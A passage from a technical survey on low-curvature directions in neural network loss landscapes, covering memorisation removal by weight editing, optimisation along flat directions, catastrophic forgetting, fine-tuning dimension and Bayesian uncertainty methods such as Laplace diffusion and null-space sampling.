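Merullo and colleagues tested recitation by giving the model 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checking whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The edit cut the success rate from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. On famous historical quotations, where the model had to produce the last eight tokens, the rate fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off, cut the rate to 6.0 per cent on the passages but only to 60.0 per cent on the quotations, which were not among its examples.

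The deleted components also affected ordinary text. Perplexity on a separate collection rose from 19.0 to 22.8, which is an increase in loss of 0.18. That is nearly as much as plain rounding to 4 bits cost OPT-175B. The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Science questions, relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
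| University-level computer science | 26.1% | 26.3% |
| Trivia, source article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Trivia, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |

The model mostly kept its ability to reason from information in the prompt, but it lost facts and became worse at calculation. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, up to the sum 20 + 80 + 160, and then gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Rare facts suffered most. Accuracy on the heads of companies fell by 78 per cent relative to the original model, but accuracy on common facts, such as the largest city of a country, hardly changed. (The gain on Boolean expressions is only 12 questions out of 250, so it could be chance.)

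A separate measurement supports the link with memorisation. At the input to layer 22, memorised text activated the lower half of the curvature spectrum 23 per cent more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth 26 per cent more strongly.

Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with random labels on a tenth of its training images, which it could learn only by memorising them. After the edit, the classifier gave 3.5 per cent of these images their false label, down from 81.6 per cent, and gave 66.5 per cent their true label. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent, so some of the low-curvature components had been lowering its accuracy here.

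The evidence is weaker that curvature is the best way to find memorised text. A simpler edit, which deletes the components with the smallest singular values and needs no data to select them, did almost as well on the 7-billion-weight model. It cut recitation to 3.0 per cent on the passages and 17.5 per cent on the quotations, at a similar perplexity. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the 1-billion-weight model, where it cut recitation of quotations to 27.7 per cent, compared with 39.6 per cent for the simpler edit. Both methods used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

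Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the memories, and they expect some to return after further training. They do not know why arithmetic gets worse. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate them using precise mechanisms that few inputs use. K-FAC only approximates the curvature, and its smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unreliable.

Averaging over examples dilutes the curvature along directions specific to single examples. They write that these directions largely cancel in the average, but cancellation is impossible because curvatures in the Fisher information matrix are never negative. The model's predictions still depend on these directions, and the dependence shows up when curvature is measured on the examples they are specific to.

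### Learning along low-curvature directions

A direction with low curvature can still have a slope, so training can reduce the loss by moving along it. Early evidence suggested that this contributes little. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured the share of the gradient's squared length in the highest-curvature directions, using as many directions as there were classes. In several image classifiers, this share rose close to 1 soon after training began. The space spanned by the ten highest-curvature directions then changed little, whereas the next ten directions changed quickly. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning might take place mostly within the space of the highest-curvature directions.

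Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested that conclusion in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained small networks on images and text normally until about 95 per cent of the gradient's length lay in the stiff directions. They then continued training with only part of each update, recomputing the stiff directions as the weights moved. When they kept only the stiff part, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. When they removed the stiff part, the loss fell about as fast as in ordinary training, even though this discarded most of each update. The image network had only about 53 per cent training accuracy at the switch, so the effect was not confined to the end of training.

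The loss resembles a steep-sided valley with a gently sloping floor. Song and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the slope is 10 along x and 0.5 along y, so the gradient points almost entirely across the valley. Yet reducing x to zero would lower the loss by only 0.05, while reducing y to zero would lower it by 0.125. At a learning rate of 0.0001, each step removes a tenth of x but only a ten-thousandth of y. Noise from small batches keeps returning x to around ±0.01, so the gradient continues to point across the valley, while the lasting reduction in loss comes from slow movement along the valley floor.

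Changing the noise confirmed this. When Song and colleagues computed each gradient from all the training data, the share of the gradient in stiff directions fell almost to zero, and it returned when they went back to small batches. At high learning rates, the gradient pointed in stiff directions even without batch noise, because the weights bounced between the sides of the valley. Even then, removing the stiff part of the updates did not slow training.

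The stiff directions still matter for training. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reproduced the main result, but found that training without the stiff part from the start often diverged at higher learning rates. In *BSFA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) scaled the two parts separately in a small transformer. Enlarging the stiff part caused spikes in the loss and hardly changed the speed of learning. Tripling the flat part made learning much faster, but tripling both made training diverge. A practical version of this idea roughly halved the time to train language models with 72 and 134 million weights, compared with AdamW.

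Other optimisers already shift their updates towards flat directions to some extent. In one of Song and colleagues' transformers, Adam with momentum took steps averaging 2.7 times the gradient in the flat directions and 0.0004 times the gradient in the stiff ones. Plain gradient descent took steps of 0.01 times the gradient in both. *AMUSE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the optimiser Muon in a language model with 124 million weights. The gradient lay largely in the 30 stiffest directions, but those directions made up only about 1% of the update. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same division when several processors trained copies of a network and periodically averaged them.

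In these experiments, "flat" covers all but a few dozen of the stiffest directions at most. Many of these flat directions have moderate curvature, and learning may need only some of them. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* defines the "bulk" as the directions in which training leaves the initial weights almost unchanged, rather than as everything outside the stiffest Hessian directions. A small network could not learn when its training was restricted to this bulk, but restricting training to about 1,000 directions outside it worked nearly as well as unrestricted training. The failure to learn in the bulk appears to contradict Song and colleagues, but the two results are consistent if learning uses a modest number of directions that lie mostly outside the very stiffest.

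### Protecting old tasks while learning new ones

A network that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to steer the new learning into directions that are flat for the old task. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced a method for this, elastic weight consolidation, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). While the network learns task B, the method minimises

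L_B(w) + (c/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ\*)²,

where w\* holds the weights after task A, Fᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix for task A, and c sets the strength of the protection. A weight with a large Fᵢ is hard to move, and one with a small Fᵢ is free to change.

Like Optimal Brain Damage, the method uses only the diagonal and so ignores mixtures of weights. In the two-weight model at (1, 1), both diagonal entries are 1. With c = 1, the penalty is 0.01 for moving to either (1.1, 0.9) or (1.1, 1.1), but the first move raises the old loss by only 0.00005 and the second raises it by 0.022. The method therefore discourages a nearly harmless change and underestimates the damage from a harmful one by about half.

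It also does little to protect anything that only a few old examples depend on, for the same reason that memorised passages look flat on average. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 images were enough for a stable estimate of Fᵢ on CIFAR-10. But if only one example in 10,000 relies on a weight, a sample of 200 has a 98 per cent chance of containing no such example.

### How few directions fine-tuning needs

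Fine-tuning a pretrained model can succeed with very few adjustable numbers. In 2020, Armen Aghajanyan, Luke Zettlemoyer and Sonal Gupta fine-tuned language models with the weights restricted to w₀ + Pz, where w₀ is the pretrained setting, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short list of trainable numbers. They defined the intrinsic dimension of a task as the smallest length of z that reaches 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, which has more than 100 million weights, 200 numbers were enough to reach that level on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

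This does not mean that fine-tuning depends on 200 special directions, because P was random. A comparison with ordinary space helps. A random line in a room almost certainly misses any given line, but it will meet a given plane if both extend far enough. Similarly, a random 200-dimensional slice can be expected to contain a good solution only if the good solutions extend in all but about 200 of the model's dimensions. A low intrinsic dimension is thus evidence of many free directions among the solutions to the new task. (The count is rough, since the set of good solutions is curved and has some thickness.)

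Unrestricted fine-tuning changes weights more in some directions than in others. In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined how a transformer's weights change during alignment training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining. Changes to the query and key matrices favoured the directions in which their inputs were strongest. Changes to the output matrices showed almost no preference for or against the directions that most affect the model's predictions. They found the same pattern late in pretraining and under every training objective they applied to one saved model, so they attribute it to the stage of training rather than to what the model was learning.

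The gradient of a weight matrix helps explain the first half of this pattern. For each token, the gradient is gaᵀ, so strong input directions receive large updates whatever the objective. In K-FAC, strong input directions also have large eigenvalues μⱼ, which suggests that changes to the queries and keys tend to lie in higher-curvature directions. This evidence is indirect because the curvature also depends on the gradients. Ruscio and Thompson add that fine-tuning still worked when they restricted it to any single group of matrices, so the changes can also occur outside their usual location.

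Those changes can be flat for some of the model's existing skills and stiff for others. For example, the direction that Chen and colleagues' chat model learned from harmful requests was stiff for safety but flat for general knowledge.

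## Flat directions in Bayesian neural networks

Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights, whereas a Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over many settings and averages their predictions. How much those predictions differ for a given input serves as a measure of uncertainty. Flat directions matter here because the data only weakly constrain the weights along them.

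This distribution is the posterior, which Bayes' rule obtains by multiplying the prior by the likelihood, the probability that given weights assign to the data:

p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) · p(w).

In practice, practitioners draw a limited number of weight settings from an approximate posterior and average their outputs. Below, the prior is a Gaussian with precision α (variance 1/α) in every direction, and the loss is a sum over the examples.

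### Where data narrow the posterior

In a linear model, the posterior variance along an eigenvector with curvature λ is 1/(λ + α), which equals the prior variance, 1/α, when λ is zero. Maddox and colleagues prove that, with k weights and n < k observations, the posterior is as wide as the prior throughout a (k − n)-dimensional space. A linear model with 1,000 weights and 100 observations therefore has at least 900 directions in which the data leave the prior unchanged.

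The posterior contraction is the total prior variance minus the total posterior variance. If α = 1 and the remaining 100 directions all have curvature 9, the variance in each falls from 1 to 0.1, so the total falls from 1,000 to 910. The contraction of 90 equals the effective dimension, the count of determined directions from earlier.

Maddox and colleagues tested whether nonlinear networks behave similarly by sampling the posterior of a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units. With more data, the effective dimension of the Hessian rose and that of the posterior covariance fell, as in the linear case.

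The earlier straight line f(x) = θ₁x + θ₂, with one observation at x = ⅓, shows how much uncertainty a free direction can add elsewhere. Suppose the noise in the label has a standard deviation of 0.1. The flat direction is (3, −1)/√10, and a step of length t along it changes the prediction by t(3x − 1)/√10. With α = 1, the two directions contribute the following standard deviations to the prediction:

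| Input x | From the flat direction | From the stiff direction |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2.53 | 0.18 |

Nearly all the uncertainty far from the observation comes from the flat direction.

### The Occam factor

Bayesian model comparison uses the evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. In 1992, David MacKay approximated it as the likelihood at the best-fitting weights multiplied by an "Occam factor". For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, this factor is

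exp(−½α‖w‖²) · Πᵢ √(α/(λᵢ + α)).

The product compares the width of the posterior with that of the prior. A direction with λ = 99 and α = 1 contributes a factor of 0.1, because only about a tenth of the prior's range along it fits the data. A flat direction contributes a factor of 1, which does not reduce the evidence, so a model can have far more weights than data points without having low evidence.

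With α = 1, the logarithm of the product is about −125 for the made-up spectrum of 100 eigenvalues of 10 and a million of 0.00001. The large eigenvalues account for −120 of that, and the tiny ones for only −5.

Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, used the Occam factor to learn which changes to an image a classifier should ignore. Image classifiers often do better if they give the same answer for rotated or shifted copies of a picture. The training loss can't be used to choose how much rotation to allow, because requiring the same answer only constrains the network and so cannot improve its fit to the training data. The evidence can still be higher with the constraint, because it depends on simplicity as well as fit. Immer and colleagues adjusted the transformations during training by gradient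 ascent on an approximation to the evidence, without a separate validation set. Test accuracy rose by up to 8 to 10 percentage points on standard image datasets.

### Why a Gaussian misses the valley

The evidence formula comes from the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The Gaussian's precision is the curvature of the loss plus α. Researchers usually approximate the curvature with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which has no negative eigenvalues.

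The Gaussian's flat directions are straight, but the valleys in a neural network's loss are curved, so a sample that moves far along a flat direction can leave the valley. An example is the two-weight model f(x) = w₁w₂x at weights (1, 1), with 100 observations of the label 1 at x = 1, noise variance 1 and α = 1. G has eigenvalues of 200 and 0, so the Gaussian has precisions of 201 and 1. A typical sample moves about 0.07 along the stiff direction and 1 along the flat one. A flat step of length 1 changes the slope w₁w₂ from 1 to 0.5, even though a slope of 1 fits all 100 observations exactly.

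Over all samples, the slope averages about 0.5. The average loss per observation is about 0.38, compared with 0.5 for a model that always outputs 0. More observations at x = 1 would not help, because the Gaussian's width along the flat direction would still be 1. (The prior also pulls the best weights slightly towards zero, to about 0.995 each. The full Hessian there would reduce the flat width to 0.71, which still lowers the average slope to about 0.75.)

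The Laplace approximation is more accurate for the evidence. The exact Occam factor for the valley through (1, 1) is about 0.017, and the Laplace estimate is 0.019 with the full Hessian or 0.026 with G. The approximation can therefore be adequate for comparing models even when most of the weight settings sampled from it fit the data badly.

The Gaussian closest to the posterior in Kullback-Leibler divergence would fit better. Manfred Opper and Cédric Archambeau (2009) showed that its precision comes from the average curvature over the whole Gaussian instead of the curvature at its centre. In the two-weight model, this Gaussian has a width of about 0.3 along the flat direction and an average slope of about 0.985. But it covers only a short part of the valley, since the true posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.66 in the same direction.

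### Why linearising helps

Linearised Laplace draws the same weights but uses them in a linear approximation of the network, f(w) + Jd, where J is the Jacobian at the trained weights w and d is the sampled change. In the two-weight model, Jd is zero along the flat direction, so a step of any length that way leaves the predicted slope at 1. The average loss per observation falls from 0.38 to 0.005.

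Linearising also reduces the dependence on how training happens to scale the weights. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but ordinary sampled Laplace gives them very different distributions of predictions:

| | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope after a flat step of length 1, real model | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Slope after the same step, linearised model | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the slope, linearised model | 0.0998 | 0.1000 |

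The small remaining difference comes from the prior, which treats the two settings differently.

It had puzzled researchers that an extra approximation should improve the result. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, explain it by splitting each sampled change d into two parts at right angles. One part lies in the kernel of G (its null space), and the other lies in the image of G, the space spanned by eigenvectors with positive curvature. If U₀ holds the kernel eigenvectors as columns, U₁ those of the image, and Λ the positive eigenvalues, the Gaussian has covariance

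U₁(Λ + αI)⁻¹U₁ᵀ + α⁻¹U₀U₀ᵀ.

The second term comes entirely from the prior. It doesn't change the linearised network's outputs on the training inputs, because Jd = 0 there. It does change the real network's outputs, because a long straight step leaves the curved set of weights that give the same outputs. Sampled Laplace therefore adds a large random change unsupported by the data, and the network underfits, failing to fit even its training data.

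The problem should grow with the size of the network. With a million flat directions and α = 1, the kernel part of a sample has a typical length of 1,000, although each direction contributes only about 1. To test this, Roy and colleagues held the number of weights fixed and added training data, which increases the rank of G and shrinks its kernel, and found that sampled Laplace underfitted less. They suggest that cruder methods, such as treating only the last layer as uncertain, often work well because they leave fewer flat directions to sample.

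### A random walk that adapts to the curve

Roy and colleagues replace the single Gaussian step with many small ones. They measure the length of a small step ε by how much it changes the training outputs, so its squared length is εᵀGε for squared error. Under this measure, two settings are at distance zero exactly when a continuous path with constant training outputs connects them. A random walk can then take its shape from G at each point:

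1. Start at the trained weights and compute G.
2. Draw a random vector, remove its part in the kernel, and divide its component along each remaining eigenvector by √λ.
3. Move a small distance along the result and recompute G at the new weights.
4. Repeat for a fixed total time and keep the final weights as one sample.

This method, Laplace diffusion, moves across the valleys and changes the training predictions only as much as the curvature allows. It does not linearise the network. Linearised Laplace corresponds to taking the whole walk in one step. To save computation, the simulation leaves out a correction for how G changes along the way.

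The opposite walk stays in the kernel and follows a curved valley. Roy and colleagues prove that its samples all agree on the training data. On a new input, the samples disagree if any point in the connected valley gives a different prediction. The experiments used the walk across the valleys, so they test the benefit of removing flat directions rather than exploring them.

The networks were small image classifiers with 44,000 weights for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and 270,000 for CIFAR-10. All three methods used the same prior precision on each task.

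| Test accuracy | Sampled Laplace | Linearised Laplace | Laplace diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

Sampled Laplace was close to guessing among ten classes on the first two tasks. It did better on CIFAR-10 because Roy and colleagues had to use a high prior precision there to get meaningful samples. A high precision shortens the steps along flat directions, but it also removes almost all of the uncertainty.

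The diffusion also detected unfamiliar images best. Detection is usually scored by the probability that an unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so random guessing scores 0.5. When a network trained on digits had to detect images of clothing, the diffusion scored 0.91, linearised Laplace 0.76 and sampled Laplace 0.50. When the CIFAR-10 network had to detect photographs of house numbers, the diffusion scored only slightly higher than linearised Laplace, 0.862 to 0.854.

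Roy and colleagues report an average negative log-likelihood of 0.001 for the diffusion on Fashion-MNIST, which cannot be right. Each wrong answer adds at least 0.69 to the total, so an error rate of 9.4 per cent implies an average of at least 0.065. The accuracy figures do not have this problem.

The experiments also leave open which directions count as flat. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and each gives nine conditions, so the conditions far outnumber the 44,000 weights. Apart from symmetries and inactive units, most low-curvature directions probably have a small positive curvature, so the split between kernel and image depends on a threshold. A diagonal or layer-by-layer approximation to G would also break the theory's guarantee, because it has a different kernel.

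### Sampling only the null space

Marco Miani, Hrittik Roy and Søren Hauberg (2025), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, keep the part that Laplace diffusion removes. Their samples vary only within the null space, with variance 1/α, and they use the linearised network for predictions. The training predictions therefore do not change at all, and all the uncertainty appears on other inputs. For a new input with a single output and Jacobian J(x), the variance is

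‖J(x)(I − P)‖²/α,

where P projects onto the space spanned by the training Jacobians. If the new input depends on the weights in the same ways as the training inputs do, the variance is zero. In the straight-line example, the formula gives the standard deviations in the flat column of the table.

Computing P directly would require inverting a matrix with one row for every output of every training example. For 50,000 images and ten classes, this matrix has 500,000 rows and takes up a terabyte in 32-bit numbers. Miani, Roy and Hauberg avoid this inversion with an old method, alternating projections. A vector is in the null space for the whole dataset only if it is in the null space for every batch, so they project a random vector onto each batch's null space in turn and repeat the cycle.

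Projecting onto two planes in turn, in ordinary space, shows why this converges. If the planes meet at 60 degrees, each projection halves the distance to the line they share. At 10 degrees, halving the distance takes about 45 projections. When the network has many more weights than there are conditions imposed by the data, each cycle takes about as much computation as one pass of training.

On CIFAR-10 test images, the resulting classifier matched the original network's accuracy (89.4 per cent) and negative log-likelihood (0.422). It did not underfit, but averaging over the samples did not improve its predictions on images like those in the training set. Modelling uncertainty only in the last layer gave a slightly better negative log-likelihood of 0.406.

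The method becomes computationally demanding when each example has many outputs. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single position in a text requires a matrix with 2.5 billion entries. A less demanding version preserves only the loss on each example, so it needs only one row per example. This allows more changes, as in the earlier walks that held the loss fixed instead of the class scores. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 85.5 per cent and the negative log-likelihood rose to 2.64.

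### Larger networks

A full covariance matrix for a network with 200 million weights has 4 × 10¹⁶ entries. Miani, Lorenzo Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos Uncertainty Score*, store only compressed versions of the leading eigenvectors of G and treat everything perpendicular to them as flat. The compression preserves the lengths needed for the variance formula to within a controllable error. They compared the resulting score with a low-rank version of linearised Laplace, allowing each method as much memory as three copies of the weights:

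| Training data and unfamiliar images | Weights | Null-space score | Linearised Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clothing | 15,000 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST, digits | 40,000 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Faces, food | 4 million | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet, volcanoes | 200 million | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet, odometers | 200 million | 0.37 | 0.41 |

For ImageNet, the researchers left some classes out of training and used them as the unfamiliar images. The null-space score usually did better than linearised Laplace, but in two of these tests both methods scored worse than chance, giving unfamiliar images lower uncertainty than familiar ones. An ensemble of separately trained networks scored 0.94 in the digits test but only 0.46 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures come from a single trained network, so small differences may be due to chance.

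*VIKING* (Fadel and colleagues, 2025) samples from both spaces, using the same projection to learn one width for the null space and another for the directions outside it. It outperformed IVON, a strong method that gives each weight its own independent uncertainty, with the same memory but noticeably more computation. For curved valleys, one could first move along the valley with a width set by the prior, then across it with a width set by G. This would keep both sources of uncertainty without the straight step that makes sampled Laplace fail.

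These networks are still small next to language models with billions of weights. The number of outputs is a further obstacle for language models, so a calculation that works for an image classifier with 200 million weights may be impractical for a language model of the same size.

### Four ways to handle flat directions

The methods differ in which part of the posterior they keep and what they compute:

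| Approach | Treatment of flat directions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Linearise the network | Keeps them, but they cannot change training predictions | Predictions come from an approximation of the network |
| Restrict inference to a subspace | Fixes the weights in all other directions | Misses uncertainty outside the subspace |
| Project onto the null space | Keeps only the flat directions | Adds no uncertainty on the training inputs |
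| Work with functions | Treats equivalent weights as one function | Requires very large matrices or further approximations |

Pavel Izmailov and colleagues took the second approach in *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019), sampling within a small space of directions chosen to contain varied networks. Maddox and colleagues think their own results explain its success, since the posterior is as wide as the prior along most of the ignored directions. But the choice of subspace matters. Immer and colleagues note that methods restricted to the last layer failed to learn useful invariances on harder image datasets.

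Working with functions rather than weights removes the redundancy altogether. A linearised network with a Gaussian distribution over its weights is equivalent to a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The prior covariance between the outputs at inputs x and x′ is J(x)J(x′)ᵀ/α. A symmetry direction v adds nothing to this covariance because J(x)v = 0 for every input x. But exact calculations again require a matrix with a row for every training output, so large datasets need approximations.

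### Redundant samples or useful uncertainty?

Maddox and colleagues argue that sampling flat directions wastes computation because they contain no useful variety. This is correct for exact symmetries, but most other flat directions are flat only for the data used to compute the curvature. In the straight-line example, ignoring the flat direction would reduce the standard deviation at x = 3 from 2.54 to 0.18, although the only observation is far away at x = ⅓.

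The evidence from real networks depends on the kind of input. Maddox and colleagues took long random steps that barely changed the predicted labels of ordinary test images, whereas Huang and colleagues took steered walks that changed many predicted labels on sketches. A Bayesian sampler draws directions at random, so its samples' predictions may differ much less than those of the steered networks did.

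The detection results do not settle the question. Sampling from the null space alone can detect unfamiliar images (the Fashion-MNIST network scored 0.94), but Laplace diffusion, which removes the null space, also detects them well. The two studies used different networks and measures of uncertainty, so their scores are not directly comparable. A better test would split each sampled weight change into its flat and stiff parts, apply them separately to the same network, and compare how much each part makes predictions disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

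Flat directions may reveal which inputs are unfamiliar, but the prior sets the size of the uncertainty along them. In the null-space method, doubling the prior variance doubles the predictive variance on every input. This leaves the ranking of inputs and the detection scores unchanged, but it changes how confident the network appears on each input. The evidence can help choose α, but only through the size of the trained weights and the directions that the data determine.
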